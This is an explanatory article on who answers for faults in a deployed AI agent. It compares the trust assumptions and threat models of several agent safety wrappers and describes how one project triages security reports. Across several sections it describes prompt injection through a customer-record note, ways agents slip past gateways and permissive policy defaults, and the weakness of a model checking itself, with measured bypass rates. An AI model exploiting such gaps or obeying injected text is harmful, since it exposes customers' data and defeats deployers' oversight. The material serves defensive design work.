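# Who is responsible for what in a deployed AI agent: safety wrappers, agent frameworks, model providers and vendors

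## What are the parts of a deployed AI agent, and who supplies each one?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to choose actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and carries them out. The model itself only produces text, so somebody has to write a second program that sends the model its input, reads the reply, performs the operation specified in the reply and sends back the result, repeating this until the task is done. Few organisations write all of this themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Twenty of the 30 also support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. A fault in such an agent can therefore lie in a part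 that the organisation running it did not write and may be unable to fix.

Suppose a lender puts an agent on its website to answer customers' questions about their loans. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use and sets its permissions. It pays for access to a hosted model, a language model that runs on someone else's servers. The company that trains or serves the model is the model provider. The lender downloads an open-source agent SDK (software development kit), also called an agent framework, which is a code library that sends context to the model, reads the model's tool calls and runs those tools. Around the SDK it puts an open-source safety wrapper, software that checks, limits or logs the agent's inputs, outputs or actions without changing the model. The lender's own engineers write an MCP server, a small program that makes customer records available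 to the agent as tools. A cloud host rents the lender the machines that run the SDK, the wrapper and the MCP server. This lender is hypothetical, but Microsoft (2026) includes a loan-processing scenario for banks with its own open-source wrapper, the Agent Governance Toolkit.

The lender downloads the SDK and ends up running the harness, which is the whole program around the model. The harness includes the loop that executes tools, the permission prompts shown to a person, and the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) counts as harness everything a multi-step agent needs between a person and the model provider.

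### One tool call, step by step

A customer asks whether she can move her March payment to the end of the month. The SDK assembles the context from the lender's standing instructions, her message, and a description of each available tool and its arguments. The SDK's code could alter any of this, but its maintainers normally see none of it because the code runs on machines the lender rents. They influence the exchange only through the version the lender last installed.

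The whole context then goes to the model provider, including the tool descriptions but never the code behind them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the reply as a structured block with the name of a tool and its arguments. In this example, the reply is a request to read the record for one account number. The model does not run anything itself, and only the provider can change the model.

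Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and the wrapper decides whether to allow it. The wrapper compares the request with a policy the lender wrote, which might allow the agent to read only the logged-in customer's record. The wrapper's maintainers, like the SDK's, supply code and see no traffic. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists the limits of this check in the Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit judges each action separately, so an agent with permission to read a customer database and post in a chat channel could publish the customer list in two approved steps. If the lender forgets to load any policy, the toolkit allows everything by default, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

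Once the wrapper allows the call, the SDK passes the account number to the MCP server, which looks up the record and returns it. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs and the full conversation stays with the application, but the server controls what it sends back. According to the protocol's specification, tools amount to arbitrary code execution and the protocol "cannot enforce" its own security principles, so consent and access control depend on whoever builds the application, in this case the lender.

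Finally, the SDK sends the conversation back to the model with the record attached, and the loop repeats until a reply contains no further tool request. The customer's record has now gone from the lender's database to the provider's servers. Because the model reads the record, the agent is also exposed to prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. An attacker who can write a free-text note in the record could use it to tell the agent to email the file to an outside address, without touching the SDK, the wrapper or the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data in the system.

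The cloud host takes no part in any of these steps, but it controls the hardware underneath the lender's side of them.

The sequence is different for tools that the provider runs itself. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the response reaches the customer's application. AWS offers a similar server-side mode on Bedrock, its service for hosted models. If the lender turns on one of these tools, the provider carries out that step of the loop, and once the work is complete, a wrapper on the lender's machine can log what happened but can't stop it.

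The division between model and harness is also somewhat blurred. Anthropic has trained Claude on the exact formats of certain tools, and Claude calls those tools more reliably than equivalents that a customer designs. For a similar reason, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a description of a harness include the model version it goes with. If a new model version starts sending malformed requests to an old SDK, each supplier can reasonably blame the other.

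### Services and packages

Who can repair a part depends largely on whether the lender uses it as a service or holds a copy.

| Part | Supplier | Who can write a fix | What puts the fix into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model provider | The provider | The provider changes its service |
| Agent SDK | Open-source maintainers | The maintainers, or the lender in its own copy | The lender installs the new version |
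| Safety wrapper | Open-source maintainers | The maintainers, or the lender in its own copy | The lender installs the new version |
| MCP server for customer records | The lender's engineers | The lender | The lender releases the change |
| Rented machines | Cloud host | The cloud host, for what it runs itself | The cloud host updates its systems |
| Instructions, permissions and policies | The lender | The lender | The lender changes its settings |

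A managed service is software that the supplier runs on its customers' behalf. Customers can't repair it themselves, but when the supplier does, they all get the repair. A package is a copy that each user installs, so even after its maintainers publish a fix, the flaw remains at the lender until someone there updates the package. One company may offer the same function both ways. OpenAI offers an Agents API, for which it runs the harness and manages the infrastructure, and an Agents SDK, which leaves the customer's application in control of deployment, storage and approvals and the customer responsible for updates. Microsoft describes its toolkit as a library and states that it is not a managed cloud service.

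Programmers call a project "upstream" of the software built on it, and that software "downstream" of the project. The SDK is upstream of a wrapper that hooks into it, and both are upstream of the lender's agent. A fix in the SDK reaches the customer only after the lender installs it, and sometimes the wrapper's maintainers have to adapt their code first.

Users of a package often learn that they need to act from a CVE, a public identifier that an authorised organisation assigns to one security vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-59536 concerns a popular coding agent in which malicious settings in a code repository could run as soon as the agent opened the repository. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) lists this vulnerability among the production incidents that motivated his wrapper.

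Two other incidents on Kodathala's list give the lender reason not to install every update at once. Attackers placed backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models, on the public Python package index, and users downloaded them about 47,000 times in three hours. An MCP package for sending email, postmark-mcp, had 15 clean releases before one included code that stole messages. Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for people who maintain open-source projects, therefore applies a seven-day cooldown to the Python packages in its isolation tools. The delay gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it also leaves Magpie's users exposed for up to a week to any flaw that a legitimate release fixes.

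### Where the wrapper sits

A wrapper can run inside the agent's process, in a separate gateway, or at the operating-system level. Where it runs determines what it can observe and what it must accept without verification.

Microsoft's toolkit can run in the same process as the agent, so the wrapper receives each tool call with its arguments already decoded and the lender has no extra server to run. But the wrapper then depends on the SDK to hand over every call and to execute each approved call unaltered. *AGATE*, a wrapper that tracks where an agent's data came from, has the same dependence, and *AGATE* (2026) acknowledges that leaving the rest of the harness off the list of trusted parts does not remove it.

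Kodathala goes further and argues that a permission system inside a compromised process "is compromised along with it". That is true, but prompt injection does not by itself compromise the process. An injected note steers the model's requests without rewriting the code that receives them. If the lender's agent has only two tools, one to read a record and one to propose a new payment date, the model can't change the wrapper's rules and the check can still work. If the agent also has a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the same machine, the model may be able to edit the policy file. The safety of running the wrapper in the agent's process therefore depends a good deal on which tools the deployer gives the agent.

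A gateway moves the decision to a different machine, for which the agent holds no credentials. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. The models he evaluated in full refused between 38% and 100% of attacks. With a gateway he had built himself in place, no attack succeeded on any of the 15, but this result covers only calls that pass through the gateway. In his tests with two agent runtimes that kept their built-in file and command tools switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. The gateway's protection therefore doesn't depend on trusting the SDK's process, but it does depend on the deployer having closed every other route, on the gateway's own machine being secure, and on the keys that identify users staying secret. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes its toolkit in a similar position, between the agent's MCP client (the component that talks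 to one server) and the tool servers.

Controls at operating-system level restrict which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach, whatever the SDK does. They work only if the operating system and the person who configured them can be trusted. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that all relevant effects must pass through the sandbox. The agent runtime IronClaw confines tools that it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, whereas NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Even a sandbox around the lender's whole agent can block connections to unknown addresses but not a request for the wrong customer's record, because that request goes over the one connection the agent needs to work and, at that level, looks like any other.

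### What a threat model records

Careful makers of wrappers write these dependencies down in a threat model, which states what a system protects, from whom, and under which assumptions. Kodathala's threat model is about a page long. He assumes that an attacker can put any text in the model's input and that the gateway's own machine is sound.

That machine is a trusted component, meaning a part that the protection relies on to behave correctly but does not check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the trusted parts of a system as those whose compromise undermines its security, so each additional trusted part gives attackers another way to undermine it. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four: between humans and agents, between agents, between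 agents and tools, and between agents and the platforms that build and release software. In the lender's system, the customer record crosses a boundary when it enters the model's context, because anyone who can write in the notes field can put text into that context.

A threat or fault is out of scope when a project says it does not defend against it or will not treat it as its own vulnerability. Some projects also say who is responsible for what they exclude. The security group of the Model Context Protocol declares encryption in transit out of scope and names the working group that owns it. Kodathala excludes the behaviour of the model on the provider's side and names no one. Both exclusions are reasonable for the people making them, but someone with a bug to report can learn where to send it only from the first.

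### Three meanings of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the SDK?" can mean who is able to fix a fault in it, who has promised to fix it, or who answers for the harm if nobody does. People constantly switch between these meanings, and many disputes about agents arise because the two parties are answering different questions.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility: causing an event, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A promise to fix something is a role duty, while answering for harm includes liability and blame. The ability to fix something is not one of the four senses, but the paper requires that any party with a duty be able to carry it out in practice. A wrapper's maintainers, for example, could not sensibly promise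 to repair a hosted model. *What's my role?* (2024) names three ways that assigning duties can go wrong: nobody holds the duty, two parties hold it, or the party that holds it hasn't been told. It also notes that the law can hold someone responsible for harm they did nothing to cause.

Suppose an update to the SDK makes it skip the wrapper for one kind of tool call, and the agent shows a customer someone else's loan. The SDK's maintainers can fix this, but their licence, like that of many open-source projects, disclaims all warranty. The wrapper's maintainers may have advertised that every action passes a check, which is closer to a promise, but the broken code isn't theirs. The model provider returned an ordinary tool request and couldn't have known that the check never ran. The customer doesn't know about any of these parties and complains to the lender.

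## Which components does a safety library trust, and why?

A safety wrapper can't check everything it depends on. The lender's wrapper assumes that the operating system works, that someone loaded the policy and, usually, that the SDK passes it every call. Wrapper makers disagree about which components they can safely trust. Apache Magpie is a good starting point because its threat model is unusually detailed and a maintainer reviewed it against the code in November 2026.

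### Trusting the provider more than its model

Magpie consists mainly of skills, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to sort bug reports or prepare a release. An open-source maintainer runs them on her own computer, inside a harness such as Claude Code. Magpie's safety wrapper is a set of small programs outside the harness's sandbox. One, agent-guard, inspects shell commands before they run, and another, vetted-ops, performs only the operations on a fixed list.

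Apache Magpie's maintainers trust the person running the harness, who owns the machine and approves every change. They also trust project settings, which take effect only after review. They don't trust people who write emails, bug reports or comments. They call the model a "semi-trusted executor" because it follows instructions but makes mistakes, and because outside text can steer it. They trust the model provider only with the classes of data that a project has approved for it. They trust the harness to enforce the file and network limits that Magpie configures, and they hold its vendor responsible for defects in its sandbox. They treat a malicious provider or harness as out of scope.

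A safety library can distrust a model and still trust the company that serves it, because the two grades concern different failures. The library trusts the provider to keep the data it receives private and to return the replies the model actually produced. It distrusts the model because those replies may request harmful actions. For example, even if the provider does its job perfectly, the model may follow a malicious instruction that a stranger wrote in a bug report.

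Magpie's maintainers can intervene when a request is bad, because their programs and the person at the keyboard come between the request and its effect. They can't control data once it leaves the computer, so their controls on the provider apply before then. A check stops any skill that would send private mailing-list content to an unapproved model, and a project that approves a model needs a contract about where the data stays. The lender similarly signs a data agreement with its provider and still checks every tool call.

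Excluding a malicious provider from the threat model gives up the confidentiality of whatever Magpie's users send, but it doesn't remove the checks on tool requests. If the provider slipped a harmful tool request into a reply, the request would go through the same checks as one that came from an injected note.

The maintainers claim 36 security properties and disclaim 17. Each claim comes with any conditions, the symptom that would count as a violation, and a severity. For example, they claim that with the recommended setup the agent can't read credential files, and they rate a breach as critical. They also claim that every action that changes something waits for a person's confirmation, provided the harness's prompts are on.

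Many of the disclaimers correct what a tool's name might suggest. Agent-guard checks only a few types of command, so it won't stop a command that reads the user's SSH keys (the files that prove the user's identity to other machines). It also lets a command through if one of its checks crashes. Magpie's egress-gateway filters outgoing traffic by destination, not content, so an agent could still send secrets to GitHub if GitHub is on the approved list.

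The threat model is weakest where a claim depends on the semi-trusted executor. Apache Magpie's maintainers disclaim any guarantee that the model follows a skill, yet they claim that local settings can't weaken the safety rules. Only the model enforces this, as it reads the settings, and no code does. They also claim that installing Magpie from a fixed version tag stops if the tag no longer points to the recorded code, but for the framework itself, the agent performs this check by following written instructions. The maintainers are open about both. Relying on the model seems tolerable for the settings, because they come from people the maintainers already trust. It is harder to defend for the version check, which exists to catch tampering at the source and could be done with a few lines of ordinary code.

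### What Microsoft's toolkit takes for granted

Microsoft's threat model for the Agent Governance Toolkit has four trust boundaries. Microsoft rates the one between agents and tools as the riskiest because bypassing it can lead to code execution or data leaks. None of the four separates the agent from the model provider, or the toolkit from the SDK.

The toolkit still depends on the agent SDK. According to Microsoft (2026), it hooks into each SDK's own extension points, such as callback handlers in LangChain and task decorators in CrewAI. Developers can therefore add it without rewriting their agents, but it can check only the actions for which the SDK calls a hook.

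Microsoft's *Architecture* places the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs both the agent's code and the toolkit's. For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends a separate container for each agent, with the toolkit inside it. This helps protect the lender's other systems, but it doesn't protect the toolkit from the agent, because the two share the container. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit also supports a "sidecar" deployment on Azure's Kubernetes service. A sidecar runs in its own container beside the agent's, so an attacker who takes over the agent's process doesn't automatically control the policy engine.

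Microsoft lists the risks that remain even when the toolkit works as designed. Someone may write a policy that is valid in form but far too permissive, a person under time pressure may approve something dangerous, or a tool may misbehave within the scope the policy allows. The toolkit also doesn't track what an agent has read or which credentials it holds. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, when an attacker may get control. If the lender's agent obtains such a token to send a payment confirmation, it may still hold the token when it opens the next customer's record and reads whatever is in the notes.

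In some configurations, the toolkit silently does nothing. By default, it allows everything when it has no policies. A developer may also leave it in permissive mode, which allows everything by default. A rule that blocks a tool by name won't block the same tool under another name. The toolkit's libraries for different programming languages also write agent identities with different prefixes, so a rule for one prefix misses agents that use the other. Microsoft credits an outside red team, Periculo, with finding most of these problems. Strict mode, which denies anything without an explicit rule, covers the missing policy and the renamed tool, and the deployer can check which rules are in force with two commands.

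The toolkit denies an action when policy evaluation hits an error but allows it when there is no policy to evaluate. This is odd, because people notice a crash, while a missing file may go unnoticed for months. A library that allows actions by default is easier to add to a working agent, but that matters most during development. In production, the lender needs a library that denies actions by default. Microsoft plans to add a startup warning for toolkits that have loaded no policies.

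A part can also be correctly installed without protecting anything. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) assessed version 1.1.0 of the toolkit against a widely used list of ten security risks from the non-profit OWASP. The toolkit had detectors for nine of the ten risks, but Microsoft found that the detectors for six of them weren't connected to enforcement. For example, no adapter called the prompt-injection detector before running an action. Another check ran after each action and measured how far the output had drifted from a baseline, but let the output pass whatever the score. By default, the audit log also stored every tool call's full arguments, including any personal data in them. Microsoft concluded that the toolkit partly covered nine risks and fully covered none. It put the tenth, model theft, out of scope because the toolkit wraps model services and doesn't host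 models. Later versions may have connected some of these detectors, but a deployer can't tell from a list of features.

### Designs that assume a compromised agent

Some makers start from the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. They don't all mean the same thing by it.

AegisAgent's *Security Model* (2026) treats the agent's process as potentially compromised, because someone may have injected instructions into what the model reads. A gateway outside the process decides on each tool call, and risky calls need a person's approval. When a person approves a call, the gateway stores a hash, a short fingerprint of that exact action. Just before execution, AegisAgent's library computes the hash again and refuses the call if the two differ. A model following injected instructions therefore can't get approval to refund $10 and then refund $10,000.

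The gateway also considers the source of the content behind an action, using six levels of trust. If untrusted outside content prompted a call that would change data, the gateway forbids the call regardless of any risk score. The design defends well against a misbehaving model but much less well against altered code, because the library that recomputes the hash runs inside the process it guards. AegisAgent does not guarantee protection against a replaced library that skips this check, a compromised operating system or badly written policies.

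Agent Assembly's *Threat model* does count altered code among the attacks, including an agent with an outdated or deliberately disabled copy of its SDK. It concludes that any guarantee that depends on the SDK "is not a guarantee". Agent Assembly therefore uses the SDK as a fast first check and puts a network proxy and a central gateway behind it. Another service scans every event for secrets, even if the SDK has already done so, and ignores any claim that the data is clean. If the set of policies is empty, the gateway denies everything, which is the reverse of Microsoft's default. If an agent evades both the SDK and the proxy, probes in the Linux kernel can still observe its traffic before encryption, but this doesn't stop a leak, so the lender would have little more than evidence of it.

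A third wrapper, grith, works one level lower, on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. grith's *The threat model* places the agent entirely outside the trust boundary. For a selected list of system calls, eighteen filters score each call using only the call itself and what has happened so far in the session. The filters don't receive the prompt or use a model, so persuasive wording can't manipulate them.

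This lets grith's makers include a hostile provider or a model with tampered weights in their threat model, while Magpie's maintainers exclude both. The filters can check a connection to a strange address without information about why the agent is opening it. But they cover only part of what a hostile provider could do. According to grith's *Limitations*, grith never inspects the contents of files or network traffic. If the lender's provider secretly kept the customer records that the agent sends it in normal use, grith would register only ordinary connections to an ordinary address.

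Because grith distrusts the agent so thoroughly, it has to trust the Linux kernel and the user's account underneath it. Anyone who controls that account can stop grith. Its protection also depends on configuration. The capability filter ships with no rules and lets every call through until someone adds some, and two categories of system call are off by default.

### A trusted model with untrusted reading

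*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) appears to take the opposite approach. The threat model for its research system, FIDES, trusts the language model, the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. The attacker can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

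FIDES labels every piece of data to record whether it is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source. When data is combined, the more restrictive label applies, so a conversation containing both public and secret data is labeled secret, and one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. When the model asks for a consequential action, such as sending mail to an outside address, a policy engine decides from the labels alone, without considering the model's reasons, and refuses if the conversation contains untrusted data.

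On its own, this rule would severely limit an agent as soon as it read anything from outside. FIDES therefore stores the results that would change the label in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If a task depends on a variable's contents, a second model with no tools reads them and extracts an answer in a fixed format, such as a date. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when given suitable policies. With policies enforced, it also completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model.

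Costa and colleagues call the model "trusted" only in the sense that they assume nobody has tampered with it or is watching its traffic. They don't accept its requests at face value, and they note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy. Their trusted model is therefore nearly the same as Magpie's semi-trusted one.

Safety libraries take a greater risk when they trust tool descriptions. The lender wrote its own MCP server, so it can vouch for the descriptions. If it adds someone else's server, an attacker who controls the descriptions can put instructions into the conversation as trusted text, and the labels won't help. AegisAgent stores a hash of each server's tool definitions so that the gateway can react when they change.

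### The grades side by side

Three better-known libraries concentrate on checking text and are much less explicit about the surrounding components. The "Golden Rule" in NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations*, written for its NeMo Guardrails library, is to treat the model as a web browser under the user's complete control and everything it generates as untrusted. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* leaves authentication and authorisation to the application that owns the protected resource. NVIDIA sets no general rule for what happens when a checking service fails, so some checks may block the content and others may let it through.

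*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), the paper on Meta's library, matches each scanner to the attacks it covers but doesn't grade the provider, the SDK or the sandbox. OpenAI lists the checks in its *Guardrails* library, then says that it hasn't verified third-party services the library may use, such as the open-source framework Presidio, and that developers are responsible for what they log. OpenAI also explains that developers must set an option if they want a violation of a tool check to halt execution immediately.

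In the table, "trusted" means that the design relies on a component without checking it, "untrusted" means that it checks or limits what the component does, and "partly trusted" means that it does some of each. Few makers explicitly say how far they trust every component, so several of the marks are inferred from what the design checks and what it relies on.

| Design | Model behaviour | Provider infrastructure | SDK or harness | Sandbox or operating system | Operator | Tools |
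|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Magpie | Partly trusted | Trusted, for approved data | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Partly trusted |
| Microsoft (Agent Governance Toolkit) | Untrusted | Unstated | Trusted | Trusted | Partly trusted | Partly trusted |
| AegisAgent | Untrusted | Unstated | Partly trusted | Trusted | Partly trusted | Untrusted |
| Agent Assembly | Untrusted | Unstated | Untrusted | Unstated | Partly trusted | Unstated |
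| grith | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Costa and colleagues (FIDES) | Partly trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Unstated | Trusted | Partly trusted |
| NVIDIA (NeMo Guardrails) | Untrusted | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Chennabasappa and colleagues (LlamaFirewall) | Untrusted | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Untrusted |
| OpenAI (Guardrails) | Untrusted | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

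None of the nine designs fully trusts the model's behaviour, but six leave the provider's trust grade unstated, even though every customer record the agent reads goes to the provider's servers. In practice, a component with no stated grade is usually trusted, because a design depends on any part it doesn't check. If that component fails, the lender has no document showing that the design relied on it.

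### Reasons for leaving a component out

Makers of safety wrappers exclude a component because they can't observe it, can't constrain it, or don't own it. Any of these can be a good reason, but it can also be an excuse for a gap that the makers could have closed or at least reported.

A safety library may trust a component because it can't observe it. No program on the lender's machines can see inside the provider's data centre, so a wrapper can't credibly promise to detect misuse of data there. Magpie's maintainers are right to leave the provider's data handling to the provider. But sometimes the limit belongs to one particular design. Microsoft's toolkit misses the customer list that leaks in two approved steps, whereas FIDES tracks this kind of flow. Speed can be a reason too. grith's makers chose not to inspect the contents of reads and writes because doing so would interrupt a single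 start of Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, hundreds of thousands of times. That's a sensible choice, but the lender then needs some other control for the contents.

A safety wrapper can't tell whether the model provider is honest, but it can still block a payment to an unknown account, whoever caused the request. A threat model that rules out malicious providers in one line excludes both what such a provider does with data and the tool requests it might send. The wrapper's inability to observe the provider justifies only the first exclusion.

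A wrapper's inability to constrain a component is most convincing as a reason to trust it when the component has power over the wrapper. An attacker with root access can switch grith off, and Apache Magpie's maintainers can't stop a user from loosening the sandbox on her own computer. They could try to detect such changes, though. Several of their claims depend on the harness's confirmation prompts. With one exception, Magpie doesn't support running skills that change things when those prompts are off, but nothing in it detects this at runtime. A warning wouldn't stop anyone from switching the prompts off, but if a user forgot she had done so, it would tell her that she no longer had the protection she was counting on.

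Makers of safety libraries overextend ownership more than any other reason for trusting a component. Leaving a fault to the component's owner is reasonable when that owner exists, accepts the fault as its own and is better placed to repair it. For example, a harness vendor can fix its sandbox, but Magpie's volunteers can't. Similarly, NVIDIA reasonably leaves authorisation to the application, because the lender knows which employee may open which loan file.

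It works less well when the wrapper's makers chose the component. A developer who installs OpenAI's library to find personal data may get Presidio without having compared it with alternatives. OpenAI didn't write Presidio and can disclaim its defects, but it chose Presidio and was better placed to test it than most of the library's users.

A safety wrapper's promise still applies when the fault belongs to someone else. If the wrapper is advertised as checking every action, the check has failed when a flaw in the SDK lets a tool run without any request from the model. Apache Magpie's maintainers accept this point. They normally treat a dependency's failure as out of scope, but they make an exception when malicious code in a dependency escapes containment that Magpie claims to provide. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's documents would be more useful to deployers if they included a similar exception.

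### When the checker is the model it checks

NeMo Guardrails comes with a popular default configuration, called self-check, that fails all of these tests. According to NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations*, the library prompts a model to determine whether the user's message violates a set of content policies, and blocks the message if the answer is "Yes". The check uses the model specified in the incoming request. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Terminology* confirms that self-check rails use the main model. NVIDIA recommends self-check as a lightweight option that works with any model, and also offers a configuration with a dedicated safety model.

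Self-checking can be useful, because a model that would obey a message may still recognise it as an attack when asked whether to block it. But under NVIDIA's own Golden Rule, everything the model generates is untrusted, including its "Yes" or "No" answer. An accurate threat model for this setup would have to list the hosted model as both an untrusted component and the trusted component that checks it.

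When the same model runs an agent and checks it, the agent and the checker tend to fail together. Suppose the agent falls for 10% of attacks and the checker misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the checker misses exactly the attacks that fool the agent, 10% get past both and the checker adds nothing. With the same model in both roles, the rate is probably somewhere in between, and a single clever phrasing can push it towards 10%. The provider's role makes this worse, because a hostile provider could write the checker's verdict as easily as the agent's reply, and an ordinary model update can change both the agent and the checker on the same day.

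Safety checkers that work differently can still miss the same attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall on recorded AgentDojo runs by ten language models, in which 17.6% of attacks succeeded without protection. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that searches incoming text for known attack patterns, reduced this to 7.5%. AlignmentCheck, in which a large language model reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls, reduced it to 2.9%. PromptGuard 2 therefore missed about 43% of the attacks that succeeded without protection, and AlignmentCheck missed about 16%. If those misses were unrelated, using both checkers would let through about 1.2% of all attacks. The measured figure was 1.75%, so attacks that got past one checker were more likely than average to get past the other, even though the two use different methods and read different parts of the conversation. A model that checks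 itself has neither advantage. The test used recorded attacks of a single kind, and an attacker who knew about the checkers could presumably do better.

The combination cost something as well. The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%.

For the lender, the default self-check has a more basic problem. It examines the customer's message, so it never reads the injected note in the earlier example, which arrives in the customer's record as the result of a tool call. The lender could add a check on tool results, but it would do better to start with a rule that text can't override, such as allowing the agent to send mail only to the address on file. AegisAgent uses no language model for enforcement. Its only language model writes summaries after an incident and has no tools. FIDES shows how to limit the damage when a model has to read untrusted text. An attacker who fools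 its second model while it looks for a payment date can make it return the wrong date, but not an instruction to email the file.

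## How is a security report routed when the fault may lie in another component?

When someone reports a flaw, a project's maintainers use the trust grades and exclusions in its threat model to decide whether to treat the flaw as the project's own vulnerability. This decision is hardest when the harness, the model or a downloaded package caused the failure. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Apache Magpie, encourages its projects to publish a security model partly so that they can settle such questions quickly. Magpie's maintainers have also published the exact order of the checks they apply to a report.

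### Nine steps and a fixed list of outcomes

The triager, who sorts the reports, first establishes which component the report concerns, which inputs the attacker would have to control, what kind of attacker the report assumes, and which of Magpie's claims and disclaimers apply to it. She then goes through nine steps in order and stops at the first that fits.

| Step | What the report concerns | Outcome | Example |
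|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An exact entry on the list of known non-findings | KNOWN-NON-FINDING | None yet, because the list is empty |
| 2 | An unsupported component | OUT-OF-MODEL: unsupported-component | An unfinished installation method |
| 3 | An unsupported configuration | OUT-OF-MODEL: non-default-build | A skill that changes things, run with confirmation prompts off |
| 4 | A dependency that fails although Magpie used it as documented | OUT-OF-MODEL: dependency-contract | A hosted model that refuses to do security analysis |
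| 5 | An attacker who controls an input that Magpie trusts | OUT-OF-MODEL: trusted-input | Harmful project settings that passed review |
| 6 | An attacker with abilities that Magpie excludes | OUT-OF-MODEL: adversary-not-in-scope | Someone who already runs code under the user's account |
| 7 | A protection that Magpie disclaims | BY-DESIGN: property-disclaimed | A flood of incoming email |
| 8 | A broken claim | VALID, or VALID-HARDENING for a misuse that is easy to prevent | Magpie sends an email that it should have left as a draft |
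| 9 | Anything else | MODEL-GAP | A leak that no claim or exclusion covers |

Any of the first seven steps can close the report, and only the eighth can make it valid. If a flaw breaks one of Magpie's claims but also falls under an exclusion, the triager closes the report without considering the claim. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but one carelessly worded exclusion can cancel a promise made elsewhere in the document.

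A report that fits no other category is a MODEL-GAP, which goes to the maintainers and prompts them to revise the threat model. Every statement in the threat model is tagged with its origin, and the triager can close a report only on a statement that the maintainers wrote in the repository or confirmed on the record. If someone merely inferred a statement from the code or adopted it as a cautious assumption, she can use it to escalate a report but not to close one. The maintainers wrote or confirmed every current claim and disclaimer, so this rule mostly guards against later edits.

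### When a dependency fails

Magpie's dependencies include the harness and its sandbox, the model providers, command-line programs such as git, and the Python packages that its tools use. If one of them fails while Magpie is using it as documented, the failure is not a vulnerability in Magpie. However, Magpie is responsible if it configured the dependency against the dependency's documentation. It is also responsible if code in a dependency gets past a limit that Magpie promises, either on access to credentials or in the programs that check the agent's actions. In that case, the report is handled as a breach of that promise.

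Magpie's maintainers apply these steps to one report themselves. A Magpie tool uses a secret token to talk to GitLab, a service that hosts code. According to the report, when a reply redirects the tool to a different host, the tool sends the token there too. The tool is supported and its configuration is ordinary, so steps 1 to 3 don't apply. Step 4 doesn't assign the fault to the library that follows the redirect, because following redirects is normal for such a library and the maintainers promise that this tool won't forward credentials to another site. At step 5, they treat the content of a service's replies as untrusted.

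Step 6 needs more care than the maintainers give it. They exclude attackers who can break TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, but in their example a network attacker collects the token. The report still stands if the redirect comes from the server at the other end. No disclaimer applies at step 7, so the report reaches step 8 and is valid, with critical severity. Magpie's promise covers only eight named tools. The same bug in a ninth would be a MODEL-GAP, which would still keep the report open.

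Suppose a researcher finds a hole in the harness's sandbox. Magpie's settings correctly forbid access to a file, but the sandbox lets a command read it anyway. This is a failing dependency, so the triager closes the report at step 4. (She might even close it at step 2, because Magpie's exclusions also name the sandbox's implementation.) She closes it even if the file contains the user's credentials and the leak therefore defeats a claim that Magpie rates as critical. The maintainers can't repair the sandbox, but none of the outcomes requires anyone to forward the report to the harness vendor or to warn Magpie's users in the meantime.

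If Magpie's settings had left the file readable, the fault would be Magpie's. A similar past item, which the maintainers count as valid, concerned settings that could give the agent access to credentials.

In a third case, an attacker takes over a Python package that one of Magpie's sandboxed tools uses, and the new version reads the user's credential files. A report of this is valid and critical. The second exception applies, even though this looks like another failing dependency at step 4, because Magpie guarantees that sandboxed commands can't read those files. Magpie's threat model also includes compromised packages.

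Responsibility shouldn't depend on how the researcher demonstrates a flaw, but the exception as written seems to allow this. If the malicious package escapes through the same hole in the sandbox as before, the exception seems to make the report valid, although the triager would close a report that demonstrated the hole with an ordinary command.

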